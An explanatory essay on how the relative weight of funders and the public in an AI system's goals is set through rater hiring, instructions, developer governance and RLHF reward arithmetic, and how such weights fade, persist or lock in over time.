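# How the weights given to stakeholders when an AI's goals are first set persist over time

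## What stakeholder weights are and what it means for them to persist

A stakeholder weight is how much one party's preferences count, relative to other parties', in the goals that an artificial intelligence (AI) pursues. Anyone who builds an AI for more than one person sets such weights, on purpose or by default, because people want different things from the system. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) counts as a stakeholder everyone the system affects, whether or not they have money in it, and this often includes the public at large. The funder is the person, company or state that pays to build the AI, and can gain influence over its goals by paying. The paper leaves the company that controls a system off its formal list of stakeholders, because that company decides how the system works and has means of influence that nobody else has.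 A funder with such means may well start out with more weight than anyone intended.

Suppose a company pays for a powerful AI that will also serve the public. Everyone agrees that the company and the public should count equally, but the developers, in haste or on purpose, build a system that weights them 4 to 1 in the company's favour. In the simplest version, the AI scores each possible action by adding four times the company's rating of it to the public's rating, and acts only if the total is above zero. An action that gives the company 1 point and takes 3 points from the public scores 4 − 3 = 1, so the AI goes ahead. With equal weights, the same action would score 1 − 3 = −2, and the AI would not take it. At 4 to 1, the AI will impose any loss on the public that is smaller than four times the company's gain. By the time somebody notices the mistake some years later, the ratio may have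 changed, either on its own or because someone changed it.

### Explicit and implicit weights

The 4 and the 1 in this example are explicit weights, which anyone with access to the formula can read. Votes and shares are explicit too. A weight can also be implicit in how people set up a decision. *Aristotle's Social Choice* (Tangian, 2026) gives joint-stock companies as an example of explicit weighting and unequal electoral districts as an example of implicit weighting. If districts of 10,000 and 40,000 voters each elect one member, a voter in the smaller district has four times the weight of a voter in the larger one, even if no law states that ratio.

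Stakeholder weights in AI are usually implicit. Bachmann and colleagues observe that developers combine conflicting preferences implicitly or not at all, and that a small number of people make many of the consequential choices. These include whether to build the system, what data it learns from, who labels the data, what the training rewards, what test results justify release and which sources the finished system consults. Bachmann and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school pupils find university courses, with education authorities, parents' associations and eight educational institutions as stakeholders. If the developer asks the large institutions what they want but never asks the small ones, the small ones have a weight of zero, even though nobody wrote that weight down. Similarly, a funder whose staff write the system's instructions gains weight without a formula.

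Explicit weights can also mislead. If the funder has four votes on each action, the public has one, and a simple majority decides, the public's vote never changes the result. The stated weights are 4 to 1, but the funder has all the effective weight, meaning influence on what the AI does. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, interpret "one person, one vote" as a demand for equal influence on the outcome. They find that when delegates represent groups of different sizes, this can require votes in proportion to the square root of each group's size, though direct proportion to size is better when opinion divides along group lines. Weighted sums can mislead when parties rate actions on different scales. If the funder's ratings run to 100 and the public's only to 10, a nominal weighting of 4 to 1 behaves like 40 to 1.

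### Overweighted compared with what

Calling the funder overweighted assumes there is a right weight, and people disagree about what it is. Suppose the company has 1,000 owners and the public has 10 million members. If every person should count the same, the right ratio is 1 to 10,000, and even the agreed 1 to 1 hugely favours the funder. If parties should count in proportion to what they paid, and the company paid for everything, the public should have no weight, and 4 to 1 gives it too much. If taxpayers had paid a fifth of the money and the company the rest, 4 to 1 would be exactly right.

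Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their preferences, calls equal treatment of persons "anonymity". A rule is anonymous if its result doesn't depend on who holds which preference. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that this is enough for AI. A system that ignores everybody satisfies anonymity, and a system that affects some people far more than others arguably owes them more consideration, which an anonymous rule cannot give them.

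The case for weighting stakeholders by contribution goes back at least to Aristotle. In Tangian's account of his version, equal shares compete with shares proportional to merit or wealth. If a partnership has a capital of 100 minae, the argument goes, it would be unjust for the partner who put in one mina to take as much as the partner who put in the other 99. Aristotle accepted this for a partnership formed for the sake of wealth, but he denied that a state is such a partnership, since a state exists for the sake of the good life. The same distinction seems to matter for AI. A program that keeps one firm's accounts resembles the partnership, while a system that shapes what millions of people read and decide is more like the state.

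Tangian also derives a mixed rule from Aristotle, under which each citizen's weight is C + m_i, where C is the same for everyone and m_i rises with wealth. Whoever picks the unit for measuring wealth also sets the balance between the two parts. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) is a present-day proposal that gives contribution a large role. It would have one or more corporations with wide international shareholding develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any task a person can), within a framework that government defines. Shareholders ordinarily have votes in proportion to their shares.

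Weight can also depend on stakes, meaning how much a decision affects each party. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), hold that power in any decision should be proportional to individuals' stakes in it. They measure stakes by human flourishing rather than money alone, and they do not give anyone extra power merely for feeling strongly. On this view, votes should be equal when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a general election, and people with no stake get no say. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a theorem in which each voter's weight, for each pair of options, is the difference the choice makes to that voter's interests, after an adjustment that can favour the worse off. If everyone votes according to their interests, the weighted majority always picks the option with the greater total of adjusted interests. Without the adjustment, a measure that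 leaves one person 5 units worse off and three others each 1 unit better off passes by 3 to 1 in an ordinary vote but fails by 5 to 3 in the weighted one.

This benchmark is attractive for AI, but it is hard to use. Someone has to measure the stakes, and philosophers who accept the general idea translate it into votes in different ways. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, describe one version that sets a person's weight separately for each decision and another that gives everyone the same amount of voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Under the second, a funder could use all its voting power on the AI. The right ratio also changes over time. If 1 to 1 is fair when the system launches and ten times as many people depend on it five years later, that ratio may then favour the funder too much, even though nobody has changed the weights.

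Aristotle thought that most people are "bad judges when their own interests are in question", so funders would probably argue for weights based on contribution, and the public for weights based on numbers of people. The example stipulates that the right ratio is 1 to 1 so that persistence can be discussed without first settling that argument.

### Fading, lasting and growing

The excess fades if the ratio of the funder's weight to the public's falls from 4 toward 1, lasts if the ratio stays at 4, and grows if it rises above 4. A correction is a later, deliberate attempt, which may fail, to move the weights toward the shares that people now think are right. An excess can also fade without a correction.

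The ratio is a better measure than the funder's share of the total weight. Suppose a foreign government joins with a weight of 5, so the weights are now 4, 1 and 5. The funder's share has dropped from 80% to 40%, but the AI trades off the funder's interests against the public's as before.

Simple models with coloured balls show how the same start can lead to all three courses. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) uses them to study institutions. An urn could start with four maroon balls for the funder and one brown ball for the public. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another.

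- If the new ball always has the opposite colour to the one drawn, the urn drifts back toward half and half, because the commoner colour keeps adding to the rarer one. Page calls this the Balancing Process. The early excess fades.
- If the new ball always has the same colour, as in the Pólya Process, the proportions eventually settle, but they can settle anywhere. Starting from four and one, the average final share of maroon over many runs is 80%, so on average the excess lasts. Single runs vary a good deal, and in one run out of sixteen maroon ends up in the minority.
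- If draws of one colour add ever larger numbers of that colour, its share can climb toward 100%, as it does in what Page calls the Biased Polya Process. An excess of that colour grows.

These models don't include anyone trying to correct anything, and real weights rarely change by such a simple rule. But the models show that we can predict little about the future of the first excess from its size unless we also know the rule by which the weights change.

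Changing the weights does not necessarily undo their effects, so a report that "the bias has gone" could be true of the weights but not of their effects. Suppose the developers reset the weights in the example to 1 to 1 after ten years. The excess weight is gone, but the factories that the AI sited to suit the company are still standing, and users may have kept habits they picked up from its advice. Page gives the example of a ban on women voting, which affects how women see themselves in relation to men and continues to influence what they do after they have the vote.

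Undoing the effects may require weights that look unfair by themselves. If the weights are 4 to 1 in the funder's favor for ten years and then 1 to 1 for ten years, the funder's average share over the twenty years is 65%. To bring that average down to 50%, the weights in the second decade would have to be 1 to 4. Bachmann and colleagues point to research on this kind of balancing over a sequence of decisions, which is called temporal fairness. Whether the funder is obliged to accept that lower weight is a moral question that can't be settled from the ratio alone.

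### Path dependence and lock-in

An outcome is path dependent if it depends on early events that could easily have gone otherwise. A well-known case is the standard railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes at length. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with that gauge on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept using it. Engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge. But new track and wheels had to fit those already in use, and each new line gained by matching its neighbours, so the gauge outlasted all the equipment that first used it.

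The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that a bad outcome of this kind should not survive if people can foresee it and coordinate, since somebody could profit by fixing it. They argue that where an inferior standard does persist, the cost of changing it probably exceeds the benefit. Puffert replies that foresight is often poor, and that path dependence affects who wins and loses as well as overall efficiency. The second point is stronger in the case of the funder, because an excess weight harms the public and benefits the company, so the party best placed to remove it may have the least reason to do so.

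History can matter for a while without mattering in the long run. The Balancing Process starts out differently from four and one than from one and one, yet it ends in the same place. Page therefore separates dependence of single outcomes on the past from dependence of the long-run pattern on it, and cites a theorem that sets a demanding test for the latter. If a system has a limited number of possible states, if the chances of moving between them never change, and if it can get from any state to any other by some route, its long-run pattern is the same wherever it began. For the first weights to matter for good, at least one of those conditions has to fail. A funder with a permanent veto over any reduction in its weight would make some ratios unreachable, which is enough. (Page reserves "path dependence" for processes in which the order of events matters too. The wider sense is more common.)

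Lock-in is a stronger notion. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, defines it by what an exceptionally well-informed observer could predict. Before a feature of the world locks in, there is real uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer outcomes remain likely. Suppose the company acquires its veto in the third year. In the second year, the ratio could still have ended up at almost any value. By the fourth year, only ratios of 4 to 1 or higher are likely, so lock-in has happened, even though the ratio has not changed and may still rise.

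The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state that is "almost impossible to change", which leaves open who must find it impossible. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that rulers who could change a society but never will are a central case of lock-in. The definition by prediction covers such rulers, as well as AI-run institutions that hold to their first goals. A drawback, which the 2023 essay acknowledges, is that it treats a rash decision and a carefully considered one alike. There is also no sharp line between lock-in and other path dependence, since how much uncertainty has to disappear is a matter of degree.

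### How a language model is trained

Most of the stakeholder weights in a present-day AI come from its training. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Developers then usually train it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages that typically follow.

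Raters, people whom the developer pays to judge answers, see two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. From many such comparisons the developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

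Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 point about 73%, and a lead of 2 points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Preference optimisation then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty that rises as the model's answers drift away from those of a reference model, typically the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The penalty keeps the two models close, and the developer chooses how heavily it counts. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. In others, a written list of principles guides the judgments, and Halpern and colleagues note that the weighing of people's preferences then happens partly in writing the list.

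The standard formula for training a reward model has no term for who the rater was. It adds up all the comparisons with equal weight. If the funder's employees supply four comparisons for every one from the public, that ratio has roughly the same effect as the weights of 4 and 1 in the explicit formula.

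## How choosing and instructing human raters sets the weights

A developer who counts every comparison equally still sets stakeholder weights by deciding who makes the comparisons and what to ask them. Those decisions come near the end of a chain that starts when shareholders or other controlling bodies elect the directors. The directors appoint the executives, who approve company policy. Staff turn the policy into a written account of how the model should behave, which OpenAI calls a specification and Anthropic a constitution. They then write instructions for raters, test applicants, and train the model on the ratings of those they hire.

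The company that pays for the model also runs the lower steps in this chain, and its influence on ratings is well documented. Outside investors can act only near the top. Their preferences might reach the raters, but the public evidence doesn't show whether they do.

### Who controls the developers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became a public company in November 2026, but the buyers of its shares got little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The Class A shares on sale to the public have the remaining 49.9%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class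 share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them.

While the founders vote together, the other 49.9% can't change any general vote, so its effective weight in those votes is zero. But if most of the founders can't agree on a vote, their share follows the split among the public's Class A votes. Their share also lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days. Class A holders would then decide general matters, though the trust's right to elect most of the directors has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule even the trust.

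In The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, two people familiar with the plan describe the extra votes as a way to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Financial interest could still influence the company, because each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and gains when their price rises, although each has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

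At OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, a nonprofit has the role that the trust has at Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. When this structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation had 26% of the equity, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that a special Class N share lets the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sells its whole stake. (Confusingly, Class N is the class without votes at Anthropic.)

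OpenAI's investors have one formal way to push back. Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the company's original plan. If votes are proportional to the stakes above, the shareholders other than the Foundation have 74% and need about 67%, so holders of about nine-tenths of those shares would have to agree, including Microsoft. Even if they removed directors, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

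Investors' financial interests should have no weight on safety and security issues. Directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" on these issues, according to Delaware's attorney general, quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, and a committee of the Foundation can halt a release. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are also directors of the company, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign site. The Foundation also receives extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and Not For Private Gain worries that this gives it a reason to favour speed over caution. The chief executives of two banks, Nubank and BNY, joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026), but we can't infer from their careers alone how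 they will vote.

Investors can have more influence than their formal powers suggest. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which then had full legal control, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that people still dispute what happened, and it's hard to separate the investors' role from the employees'. The episode is good evidence that funders without a vote can help decide who runs a developer, but much weaker evidence that they can influence a model's goals, because a chief executive who owes the job partly to investors might not change what the raters see.

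### From company policy to written rules

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched documents published up to August 2025 for answers to ten questions about how AI developers set goals and collect data. The documents cover six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. All the developers aim at some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. It is often unclear who chose these aims, and Chalkidis concludes that development teams choose them on their companies' behalf, with little or no reflection on the choice. The documents also rarely explain which aim should take priority when two conflict.

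Suppose a user asks how to get a refund from the company that built the model, and the most helpful answer would cost the company money. A rule to be "helpful and harmless" doesn't settle whether harm to the company counts. If raters get no further instructions, each rater decides. If a manager adds a line about protecting the company's commercial interests, the company gains weight in every comparison the line applies to.

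*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) draws a similar contrast between thin and specific rules. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on raters' preferences.) A bare instruction to avoid harm carries hardly any of the designers' own preferences, while the principles in a constitution are often specific enough to carry many of them. When a language model replaces human raters in judging answers against such principles, as in Constitutional AI, whoever writes the principles gains much of the raters' weight, but not all of it. The model learned the meanings of words like "fair" or "rude" from its pretraining text, so the people who wrote that text also have some influence over how it interprets the principles. A developer can also ask a representative group of outsiders to write the principles.

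### Hiring, instructing and checking raters

The clearest published case of a company's preferences influencing its ratings is InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project. The researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to those of OpenAI. As Coyne recounts, they wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Before hiring, they had also compared applicants' judgments with their own, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement, and scored applicants' written answers to sensitive requests. In a voluntary survey, more of the contractors gave their nationality as Filipino or Bangladeshi than as American, so nationality alone would have been a misleading guide to whose preferences carried the most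 weight.

In Anthropic's early work, Yuntao Bai and colleagues (2022) used raters in the United States, about two-thirds of them white, and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The researchers chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter for agreement. This gave more weight to articulate Americans and less to the company's own researchers than OpenAI's procedure did. However, Coyne notes that Anthropic also ran a chat channel about hard cases, through which some of the researchers' views could still reach the raters.

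Recruitment sets the first weights in any pool of human raters. A developer who hires through one online platform, in one language and at one rate of pay gives no weight to people who don't use the platform, can't read the language or won't work at that rate.

The instructions then determine whose opinion a rater reports. Coyne's examples include "Which best fits company policy?", which asks for the company's view, and a question about whether most people would find an answer offensive, which asks for the public's view as the rater imagines it. A question about whether the system should be able to produce an answer at all calls for the rater's own judgment. Many instructions are less clear. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which one rater might read as a reference to company policy and another as a request for a personal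 opinion. Coyne calls the result fragmentation. The ratings then mix several people's preferences in proportions that nobody chose and nobody can recover afterwards.

Developers usually also check the raters' work. One method compares raters' answers with "gold" labels, which are answers the developer already has for some of the questions. Raters who miss too many may get further training or lose the job, so the method raises the weight of whoever wrote the gold labels. Another method measures how often raters agree with each other, which favours the majority of the pool. If 80% of a large pool prefers one answer and 20% the other, a rater in the majority will agree with about 80% of the others and a rater in the minority with only about 20%, so a developer who drops the raters with the lowest agreement will mostly drop the minority.

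Such checks are useful because some raters click at random to finish sooner, but a single agreement score can't distinguish carelessness from dissent. In a test of two-option questions, half of them settled and half contested, someone who clicks at random would agree with the researchers on about 50%. A careful applicant who agrees with the researchers on every settled question and disagrees on every contested one would also score 50%, and a 75% cut-off would exclude both. If only a fifth of the questions were contested, the same applicant would score 80% and pass. Whether a careful dissenter passes therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as the cut-off.

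The effects of small filters also multiply. Suppose equal numbers of applicants lean toward the company and toward the public on contested questions. If the entry test passes company-leaning applicants at twice the rate of public-leaning ones, the ratio among the people hired is 2 to 1. If later checks then remove half of the public-leaning raters and none of the others, the ratio becomes 4 to 1, as in the earlier example, without anyone having to specify it.

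Suppose the company replaces all its raters every year and, as a correction, starts advertising the job to a representative sample of the public. Each year's applicants are split 1 to 1, but the same tests leave a 4 to 1 split among those who pass, so the excess lasts even after all the original raters have left. Reusing an old set of gold labels would have the same effect, because raters hired years later would have to match the judgments of the people who wrote the labels. To remove the excess, the company has to change the tests, and it may not realise this if it thinks of them only as quality control.

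### What developers now disclose

OpenAI may no longer use the 75% cut-off, and Anthropic may no longer let its raters interpret "harmless" for themselves. Developers now publish less about such matters. Chalkidis finds that they usually explain the format of the rating task, such as whether raters compare answers or edit them. They publish much less about how they select and train raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the results, and recent documents often don't disclose how the company collected human feedback. Coyne, writing in 2026, had to take most examples of rater selection and instruction from papers published between 2019 and 2022. Outsiders therefore lack most of the facts they would need to estimate the funder's weight in a current model from its rater pool.

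The raters have also changed. For HealthBench, a set of test conversations about health that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote the marking criteria and a language model applied them. HealthBench is a test rather than a set of training data, but the same division of labour is possible in training. Expert raters give more weight to their profession's views, which is reasonable for a question about drug interactions but less obviously so for one about how much risk a patient should accept. Model judges give more weight to the views of whoever wrote the criteria and whoever trained the judge. Chalkidis reports that developers increasingly rely on data that models generate to fit a list of stated aims. A company using this process could have more influence on the ratings than OpenAI's researchers had in 2022, because it would no longer have to teach its preferences to a few dozen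 contractors who might resist or misunderstand them. Companies don't disclose enough to show whether this has happened.

### What raters are for

So far, "excess" has meant more weight for the company than a 1 to 1 ratio would give it. Whether a procedure like InstructGPT's creates an excess depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three possible roles.

On the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. On the evidence model, a rating is evidence of a fact, such as the correct dose of a drug, or of community opinion, such as how offensive people find a word. On the authority model, raters resemble a small legislature. If they are a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer has agreed to be bound by them to some degree, their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks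 they are wrong.

Each model implies its own correct weighting:

| Model | Whose preferences should count | What to do with a rater who disagrees with the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' alone | Retrain, overrule or drop the rater |
| Evidence about facts | Nobody's as such; reliable judges count for more | Find out who is right |
| Evidence about community views | Everyone's in the community, in proportion to numbers | Keep the rating |
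| Authority | Those of the public that the raters represent, under a fair voting rule | Keep the rating and normally accept the result |

Suppose 60 out of 100 raters find a joke offensive, 40 do not, and the designers agree with the 40. On the extension model, the 60 are mistaken, and the developer should record the joke as acceptable. A developer who wants evidence about community views should record that 60% find it offensive, because the aim is to measure how opinion divides. On the authority model, a simple majority vote would settle that the joke is offensive, though Coyne leaves open whether another rule would be fairer, such as one that gives extra weight to a minority the joke is about. The raters and ratings are the same in all three cases, but the company has all the weight in the first and almost none in the other two.

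Coyne argues that developers should use different models for different kinds of questions. Extension suits questions of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, because the company has something like a property right in its product and a reputation to protect. Evidence suits questions of fact and offensiveness. Authority suits political controversies, including whether the chatbot should take a side or decline to answer, because reasonable people disagree and the answer affects all of them. On this view, a 4-to-1 weighting in the company's favor could be too low for the chatbot's tone and much too high for its politics.

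Another argument for extension is that it keeps responsibility in one place. If the ratings reflect only the company's judgment, the company can't blame a panel of strangers for the harm its model does. The argument against extension is that it gives a few unelected people power over a system that affects many others. The two arguments conflict on the questions where the funder's weight matters most. The argument about responsibility seems weaker, though, since a company that follows the public's judgment can still be legally liable for what it sells.

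Some combinations of the models are incoherent. A developer can't invite raters as representatives of the public and then dismiss them for disagreeing with the company, because their authority rested entirely on their independence. Coyne warns of a worse version, in which a company advertises its ratings as the judgment of experts or the public while keeping control of the outcome. The company then appears to have handed responsibility to others, though its own preferences carry as much weight as before.

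A defender of InstructGPT's approach could reply that designers often want what the public wants. If the designers' only preference about offensive language is to follow the community's standards, a model that extends their judgment also serves the community. Coyne accepts that the two models are compatible in this case, and that the developer should then choose raters for their knowledge of the community. But the public's weight depends on the designers keeping that preference. If new owners or executives stop caring about community standards, the public can lose all its weight without any change in the formal procedure. Under the authority model, the company would have to break a commitment to remove that weight.

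Splitting the ratings by topic doesn't remove the company's discretion either. Somebody has to decide which questions count as style and which as politics, and how much each score should count toward the total. Coyne acknowledges this problem and suggests asking which of the three models applies to that decision too. If the answer is extension, the funder's preferences again determine the weights, this time through how the topics are divided and combined. In "jury learning", which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, the developer models the judgments of individual raters and then states which groups should decide the outcome and in what proportions. This makes the weights explicit, and outsiders can argue about them if the developer publishes them, but the developer still picks the jury.

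### When the raters' backgrounds matter little

Critics of rater pools often focus on demographics, and some argue that unrepresentative pools produce models with unrepresentative opinions, especially about politics. The effect may be small for more ordinary questions. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 raters, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, to judge 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who is as frightened of layoffs as the team is should admit it. Ten raters judged each dilemma by choosing between two actions, one that expressed a trait (empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness or impulsiveness) and one that went against it.

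The researchers then compared how often different groups picked the action that expressed the trait. Men and women differed by at most 2 percentage points on any trait, and English and American raters by at most 4. The largest gap between groups of a reasonable size was 6 points, with raters aged 18 to 34 picking the empathetic action 47% of the time and those aged 45 to 54 picking it 41% of the time. Even a large change in who does the rating therefore has little effect on the average. If a developer replaced a fifth of the pool, all aged 45 to 54, with raters aged 18 to 34, the average for empathy would rise by about 1 point.

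But these figures are averages over hundreds of dilemmas. Two groups could make opposite choices in every dilemma and still pick the empathetic action equally often overall. The study also had few raters from outside the two main countries, and it didn't ask about politics or the company's own interests, where one would expect larger differences. Taubenfeld and colleagues recommend repeating it with a wider range of countries and cultures.

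The choice of raters can matter even where demographics make little difference, because individuals disagree. The ten raters split almost evenly on some of the dilemmas. A company could recruit a pool that matches the population by age, sex and nationality, then keep only the people who agree with its researchers on the contested cases. This would give the company excess weight, and an outside auditor who looked at the demographics would find nothing wrong.

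## How many ratings become one reward, and whose views it favours

A reward model fitted to raters' choices reflects their disagreements roughly in proportion to how many raters hold each view. Training the language model on the reward model's scores then exaggerates any imbalance between those views, so a view with slightly more weight in the rater pool can determine what the language model does.

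### From choices to scores

The usual formula linking raters' choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Training uses it in reverse, to work out the gap between two scores from the choices. If a share p of the raters prefer answer A to answer B, then

score of A − score of B = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even split gives a gap of 0, a 55% share gives about 0.2, and an 80% share about 1.4.

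The model was built for one person whose judgment wavers. If 100 raters split 55 to 45 in favour of A, training produces the same scores as it would for a single rater who saw the pair 100 times and chose A 55 times. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this imaginary person a "mythical user". *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the mythical user's preference is the average of each group's preference, weighted by the group's share of the comparisons. Suppose company-leaning raters choose A 80% of the time and public-leaning raters choose it 20% of the time. If each group supplies half the comparisons, the pooled preference is 50%. If company-leaning raters supply 80% of them, it is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%.

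With more than two answers, the choice of answers matters too. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the others. (The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer.) Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, so A scores higher when those are the only two answers. The developer then adds C, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. Everyone prefers B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, but B now scores higher because it wins 70% (40% against A and 100% against C). Whoever picks the answers can therefore change the result while keeping the same raters. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, though somebody has to decide which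 answers count as similar.

Raters can also gain by lying. In this example, the 60% could return A to first place by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. A company whose employees do the rating could organise this more easily than scattered members of the public. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the gain in a film-recommendation test with rankings from 1,297 people. When one film's supporters misreported their other preferences, their film's chance of being recommended rose by an average of 6 percentage points under the standard method.

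Pooling also loses much of the information about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises school pupils on university admissions. The chatbot is trained on ratings from people who can pay for the service, so wealth affects the result even though nobody gave it a weight. Most of these customers are well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, American aid for students from low-income families. The trained chatbot therefore mentions the grant less, which helps richer pupils slightly and harms poorer ones a great deal. If 80% of users gain 1 point each and 20% lose 10 points each, the pooled ratings favour the change by 4 to 1, even though it leaves users 1.2 points worse off on average.

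### How a small excess becomes decisive

The penalty for drifting from the reference model is β times a measure called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new model might give, it takes the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, and it averages these logarithms over the new model's answers. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This means that reward − β × ln(new probability / reference probability) is the same for every answer, and rearranging gives the standard result:

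new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the developer's software rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. β sets the size of the penalty for drift. When β is small, even slight differences in reward can move the model a long way. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual values as between 0.01 and 0.1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, has the same solution.

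Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two answers, one of which suits the company. Under a fair weighting, 45% of the pool would prefer the company's answer, but having too many company-leaning raters raises this to 55%. The reward gap then moves from about −0.2 to +0.2. With β = 0.05, gap / β moves from −4 to +4. Since e⁴ is about 55, the odds that the model gives the company's answer rise from about 1:55 to 55:1, or from about 2% to 98% of the time.

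For two answers that start out equally likely, Slocum and colleagues' result amounts to raising the odds in the pool to the power 1/β. A β of 0.05 means the 20th power. Larger values of β soften the effect:

| β | Use of the company's answer at 45% support | Use at 55% support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 1 in 500 million | almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
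| 1 | 45% | 55% |

The same arithmetic makes partial corrections look useless. If raters always choose their own side's answer and the pool is 4 to 1 in the company's favour, a β of 0.05 gives the public's answer odds of about one in a trillion. Cutting the ratio to 2 to 1 raises the odds to about one in a million, still too low for users to notice. At 11 to 9 the public's answer appears 2% of the time, and at 1 to 1 it appears half the time. A company could remove most of the imbalance, see no change in the model's behaviour, and conclude that the rater pool wasn't the problem. But where opinion is nearly even, a small correction can reverse the outcome.

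Developers have good reason to keep β low. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, but the reference model gives the wrong one nine times out of ten. With β = 1, the trained model would be right only 68% of the time. With β = 0.1, it would almost always be right. A low β suppresses mistaken ratings and minority opinions alike, because the formula treats them the same way. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one widely used dataset from Anthropic. Much of that disagreement may be random error, in which case some overweighting of the majority does more good than harm.

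The result also depends on the reference model. If it gives the company's answer 99% of the time and only 45% of raters support that answer, training with β = 0.05 cuts its use to 64%. If the reference model gives it 99.99% of the time, training cuts its use only to 99.4%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the general result that the shift approaches zero as the reference model becomes certain. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this as the extreme form of "preference collapse". A funder whose staff write the example answers for supervised fine-tuning can therefore gain influence that raters can't easily remove.

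Some developers increase the majority's lead before this step. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects record only which answer in each pair most raters preferred, and discard how the raters split. If five raters drawn at random from the pool judge each pair, an answer that 55% of the pool prefers will be recorded as the better one 59% of the time, and an answer that 80% prefer will be recorded as better 94% of the time.

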